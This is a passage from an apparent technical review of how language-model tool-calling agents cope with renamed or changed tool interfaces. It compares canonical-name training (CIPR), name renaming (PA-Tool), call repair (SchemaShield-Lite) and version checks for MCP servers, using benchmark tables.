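| ToolRL | Original | 73.3 | 40.6 | 32.7 |
| | Canonical | 70.7 | 49.5 | 21.2 |
| Several interfaces | Canonical | 74.0 | 54.2 | 19.8 |
| CIPR | Canonical | 74.9 | 56.1 | 18.8 |
| **Qwen3.5-4B**, before training | Original | 84.2 | 73.9 | 10.2 |
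| | Canonical | 82.0 | 73.7 | 8.3 |
| ToolRL | Original | 84.8 | 76.4 | 8.4 |
| | Canonical | 84.6 | 73.4 | 11.1 |
| Several interfaces | Canonical | 84.8 | 79.7 | 5.1 |
| CIPR | Canonical | 85.0 | 80.7 | 4.2 |

On Qwen2.5-3B, CIPR raised accuracy on changed interfaces from ToolRL's 40.6 to 56.1. Using the adapter to hide the real names from the ToolRL model, with no further training, accounts for 8.9 of those 15.5 points. Training on several interfaces adds 4.7, and the consistency terms add 1.9. The untrained model with the adapter has a gap of 18.3 points, slightly smaller than CIPR's, but its accuracy is much lower.

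On Qwen3.5-4B, the adapter alone lowers the ToolRL model's accuracy on changed interfaces by 3.0 points. Training on several interfaces then adds 6.3 points, and the consistency terms add 1.0. In both cases, the new part of the method contributes the least.

The 95% confidence intervals are at most ±2.0 points for an accuracy and ±1.5 for a gap. Training on several interfaces reduces the gap relative to ToolRL by 12.9 points for one model and 3.3 for the other, well outside the intervals. Adding the consistency terms reduces it by a further 1.0 and 0.9 points, which is within them. The terms' effect exceeds the intervals in only three cases: the two groups with cheaper or faster tools on Qwen2.5-3B (2.1 and 2.7 points) and the group with no stated preference on Qwen3.5-4B (2.3 points). Even these are uncertain, because the intervals reflect only the choice of test items. Tajdini and colleagues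 trained each model once, and a second run might differ by a point or two.

The changes are also less novel than they sound. Some twins in training were described as slower, and the model got no reward for calling them. A test where the faster tool is the right one is similar. On Qwen2.5-3B, the consistency terms raised scores by 2.1 to 5.6 points on each speed change and by at most 1.3 on each cost change, as expected if the model had learned to avoid anything described as slow. But on Qwen3.5-4B, scores on the cost changes improved at least as much as on the speed changes, so this can't be the full explanation.

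Tajdini and colleagues sorted Qwen3.5-4B's errors on requests with no stated preference and found that calls to the costlier or slower equivalent, previously the largest class of error, fell by 25 points to about a quarter of their former level. The baseline was the ToolRL model behind the adapter, which scored 52.3% on these requests, compared with 60.2% with its own names, so some of the improvement reverses harm from the adapter. Argument errors hardly changed, at about 12% of calls to the right tool, because the consistency terms don't cover arguments.

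The CIPR model also made no call on 388 more of the 30,012 test items. In one, the user ordered a burger and asked for a description of the tools first. The model described both tools, pointed out that one was cheaper and asked whether to go ahead with it. The checker marked this wrong, though many users would be satisfied.

### Position as the next shortcut

Canonical names remove one clue but leave others, most obviously the order in which the tools are listed. Tajdini and colleagues tested the effect of order on Qwen2.5-3B with requests for the cheaper or faster tool, listing the right tool once before its worse equivalent and once after it.

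| Training | Right tool first | Worse tool first |
|---|---|---|
| ToolRL | 59.7 | 32.4 |
| CIPR with one added tool, no twins or shuffling | 70.8 | 16.5 |
| CIPR with shuffling, no twins | 36.3 | 59.9 |
| CIPR with twins and shuffling | 60.5 | 46.9 |

All four models saw canonical names. The model trained with a single added tool succeeded mainly when the right tool came first, so it had apparently learned a shortcut based on position. Shuffling without twins reversed the preference. Only twins and shuffling together brought the results for the two orders close, and they still differed by nearly 14 points. CIPR's advantage over ToolRL here comes almost entirely from the order that puts the worse tool first.

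The same problem could affect function masking, because a model that can't rely on names may still ignore descriptions and use whatever else predicts the answer in its training data.

### What happens when the real names return

CIPR training did not remove the model's tendency to follow misleading tool names. The adapter prevents the error by hiding the real names. In the cost and speed tests, the worse tool has the familiar name and the right tool has a new one. With the right tool listed first, the CIPR model scored 60.5% with canonical names but only 28.7% with real names, about the same as the 29.6% that the ToolRL model, which had ordinary training, scored with real names.

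Training may still reduce the tendency. CIPR's training examples contained no real names, so the model could not learn from them that real names can mislead. The RoTTuning model, which Ye and colleagues trained on shuffled names, lost far less performance under noise than one trained on clean traces.

Renaming `search` and `click` to `find` and `press` had cut AgentLM-7B's WebShop score from 78.9 to 5.5. Tajdini and colleagues used the released model as a teacher and trained a copy of it to make the same choices under canonical names, with only the rescoring term added. The copy scored 81.0 with canonical names and 76.0 when it saw `find` and `press` directly, without the adapter. This training largely removed the habit of writing two particular words, the clearest case of brittleness from trace training.

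They then swapped the names, so that `search` performed a click and `click` performed a search. Both the original model and the copy scored zero. The copy no longer needed the old names, but it still used each name according to its ordinary meaning. A zero is less surprising in WebShop than it would be elsewhere, because an agent that passes its keywords to `search` probably never gets past the first page.

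In this experiment, the released AgentLM-7B scored 75.7 behind the adapter with no further training, but only 2.4 when Gu and colleagues replaced the same two actions with the symbols z1 and z2. The gap is puzzling because both changes replace a familiar name with a meaningless one. The setups also differ in other ways, since the scores with the original names were 78.9 and 55.2, and neither study isolates the cause. If the 75.7 holds up, a few lines of translation code would have fixed most of AgentLM's failure, and CIPR added only about 5 points to that.

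### Longer tasks and noisy names

Most BFCL items need only one turn. On τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer over a whole conversation, the ordinary ToolRL model did better than CIPR under every condition. These are the rewards for Qwen3.5-4B, with the three groups of changes averaged.

| Training | Airline, original | Airline, changed | Retail, original | Retail, changed |
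|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 71.2 | 65.3 | 59.2 |
| ToolRL | 76.0 | 73.4 | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| Several interfaces | 74.0 | 69.2 | 58.1 | 56.9 |
| CIPR | 68.0 | 71.9 | 57.3 | 56.3 |

CIPR has the smallest gap in both domains, and its gap on airline tasks is negative, but this is because it scores lowest on the original interface. A developer who chose an agent by its gap would pick CIPR, even though it scored lower than the ToolRL model on every version of the task. The intervals are wide, between 12 and 14 points on the original airline tasks and between 4 and 11 on the retail ones, so no single comparison is conclusive, but all eight favor the ToolRL model.

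Canonical names are a likely reason for the loss. Descriptive names help an agent in a long conversation, where it may have to choose among many related tools. The model trained on several interfaces also worked with canonical names, and it lost about as much as CIPR on the retail tasks.

Results on RoTBench, which corrupts names, also count against the consistency terms. With canonical names, the Qwen3.5-4B model trained on several interfaces scored 49.0% on the four corrupted levels combined, compared with 39.7% for the CIPR model. The difference is well beyond the intervals of about ±3.5 points. On Qwen2.5-3B, the two tied at 36.3%.

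The largest CIPR model, Qwen3.5-9B, lost more accuracy to corruption with the original names than with canonical names, but still scored higher. With the original names, its score fell from 57.1% at the clean level to 52.0% at the corrupted ones. With canonical names, it fell from 46.7% to 46.4%. The original names gave better scores because most of them were still informative.

### Giving the model names it would have chosen

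If names carry useful information, software could improve them rather than remove them. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) observe in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* that small general models often call plausible tools that are not on the list. Their method, PA-Tool, prompts the model 32 times to name a tool from its description, then picks the name that has the most others within a few characters of it. If the model repeatedly generates `get_weather`, `getWeather` and `get_weathers`, PA-Tool picks one of these over a single `meteo_lookup`. The new name goes into the prompt, and a table translates calls back to the real name.

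On RoTBench's clean level, this raised tool selection scores by 5.7 to 10.5 points for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose from 58.1% to 68.6%, and calls to nonexistent tools fell by 80% on another test, MetaTool.

Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to familiarity, since a model should handle names better if it has seen many like them. A simpler explanation is that the new names are more informative. In MetaTool, for example, `Figlet` became `ascii_converter` and `ad4mat` became `track_traffic`. Three annotators who compared the names without knowing their origin found the new one easier to understand in 52% of cases and the old one in 10%. Names written by two software engineers worked nearly as well for Llama 3.1 8B, and better for Qwen2.5-3B on two of the four subtasks.

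PA-Tool's renaming helps less after fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 MetaTool examples and then on twice as many. On RoTBench, whose tools were not in that data, PA-Tool added 4.7 points to the first model's accuracy and 2.8 to the second's, compared with 10.5 for the model without fine-tuning. Neither fine-tuned model reached the 68.6% that the model without fine-tuning achieved with renaming. Doubling the training data also lowered RoTBench accuracy without renaming from 61.0% to 59.1%, a small sign that the model was becoming more specialized to its training tools.

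Constrained generation is a stricter software fix that prevents the model from writing an unlisted name, because the serving program lets it choose only tokens that continue a valid call. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's tool selection on RoTBench from 49.5% to 78.1%, a much larger gain than renaming gave, mainly because it eliminated malformed output. The results on MetaTool were mixed. A cruder fix, replacing an unknown name with the most similar listed one after the model has written it, gained less than 3 points.

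### Checking the call and repairing it once

Chattopadhyay and colleagues built SchemaShield-Lite, which intervenes only when something has gone wrong. For example, the weather tool's `city` parameter may have become `location` while the model still calls `get_weather` with `city="Oslo"`.

1. **Validation.** A program compares the call with the current schema and writes a report, here that the required field `location` is missing.
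2. **Retry over the visible tools.** If the call doesn't name a tool at all, the model gets another chance to choose one from the list. The example skips this step because the call names `get_weather`.
3. **One constrained repair.** The model receives the conversation, a compact summary of the tool, its own faulty call and the report. Where the provider permits it, the software forces the model to call that same tool, so it has only the arguments to correct.

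If the call passes validation, the model's output goes through unchanged. The test used Qwen3.5-9B on the 300 DICE-Bench dialogues and the harsher 200-item BFCL version described earlier. The two retry baselines come from separate runs, whose scores without help were within a point of those shown.

| After the interface change | DICE-Bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7 | 58.0 |
| Same prompt again | 72.7 | 61.0 |
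| Told that the call was invalid, with a list of tool names | 75.3 | 62.5 |
| SchemaShield-Lite | 81.3 | 80.5 |

A second attempt alone hardly helps, so most of the gain depends on the contents of the repair prompt and on the constraint. Retrying when the tool name is missing is also important. Without it, accuracy after repair was 78.0% on DICE-Bench and 72.5% on BFCL.

The method recovered 19 of the 22 DICE-Bench dialogues and 33 of the 45 BFCL requests that the interface change had broken, and it broke none that the model had got right. These recoveries make up about two thirds of the total gain on DICE-Bench and three quarters on BFCL. The rest of the gain (10 dialogues and 12 requests) came from cases where the model had also failed on the original interface, so the method also corrected errors unrelated to the change.

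A repair prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so if the model writes the correct call after reading that `location` is missing, it was already able to use the new schema and had made a slip. This evidence is for Qwen3.5-9B, a general model, and nobody has tested repair prompts on a caller with narrow trace training. Such a caller might not recover, since one agent in the transcripts from Gu and colleagues wrote `click` again immediately after an error message with the instruction to use `press`. Forcing the tool's name would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't stop an agent from filling in parameters it learned from its traces.

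Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried putting the tool summary into the first prompt, with no repair afterwards. On BFCL, accuracy on the changed interface rose from 64.0% to 81.0%. In this experiment the software had access to the identity of the correct tool, so the summary may have revealed the answer by singling out that tool among the distractors.

Repair ran on 16% of the DICE-Bench dialogues and 32% of the BFCL requests. It increased token use by 33% on DICE-Bench and 47% on BFCL, relative to the calls on the changed interface. In a timed rerun, 27% of requests needed a repair call, which took 13 seconds, adding about 3.5 seconds to the average request.

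The method's benefit depends on the model. It raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 63.5% to 84.5% on BFCL, but Llama-4-Scout only from 63.5% to 66.5%. Llama often omitted the tool name even on the retry, which left 43 calls with nothing to repair. The method recovered only 1 of the 11 requests that the change had broken.

### Calls that pass the check and are still wrong

A validator accepts `get_past_weather(city="Oslo", date="2027-03-14")` because the call is well formed, even though it uses the wrong tool. Few of the failures that the interface change caused were of this kind. Among all failures on the changed interface, including those that predated the change, 22 of 85 on DICE-Bench and 11 of 84 on BFCL passed validation and so never reached the repair step. Those 22 make up about two fifths of the 56 DICE-Bench errors that remained at the end. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also warn that the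 same repair could make a call to a malicious tool succeed if someone has added one to the tool list.

A valid call can have the wrong effect even when the model makes no mistake. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, studied servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. If a call leaves out the `private` field, version 1.4 of GitHub's server creates a private repository, while version 1.3 creates a public one. A model that reads the newer definition can correctly omit the field to create a private repository. But if an administrator rolls the server back before the call runs, the call creates a public one. The call is valid under both schemas, and neither training nor repair would catch the error.

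In another case, two versions of a Git server had identical tool definitions, but the older one executed a dangerous argument that the newer one refused. Such a difference does not appear in a model's prompt.

Kim and Kang's remedy records the server version the model was reading when it wrote a call. The call may run on another version only if software has checked that its effect would be the same. They compared this with simpler policies on six pending calls, three of which would have created public repositories under the new version. Their method ran the three safe calls and blocked the others. Requiring the exact original version blocked all six, while approving the new version as a whole ran all six, including the unsafe ones. Having the model write `private: true` explicitly would also have avoided the problem.

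### Software the model has not trained with

Canonical names lowered the ToolRL version of Qwen3.5-4B's score from 60.2% to 52.3% on requests with no stated preference, and helped only after the model had trained with them. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' household agents benefited much less from fuller tool information when it first appeared at test time than when they had trained with it. Brief extra training recovered only part of the difference.

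A developer who wants to put an adapter in front of a fine-tuned caller therefore has to choose it before training, or test the combination rather than assume a cleaner interface will help. Repair is easier to add later because it doesn't change valid calls. PA-Tool is somewhere in between. It changes the names the model reads, but to ones closer to what the model would write anyway, which may be why it still helped after fine-tuning, though by less.
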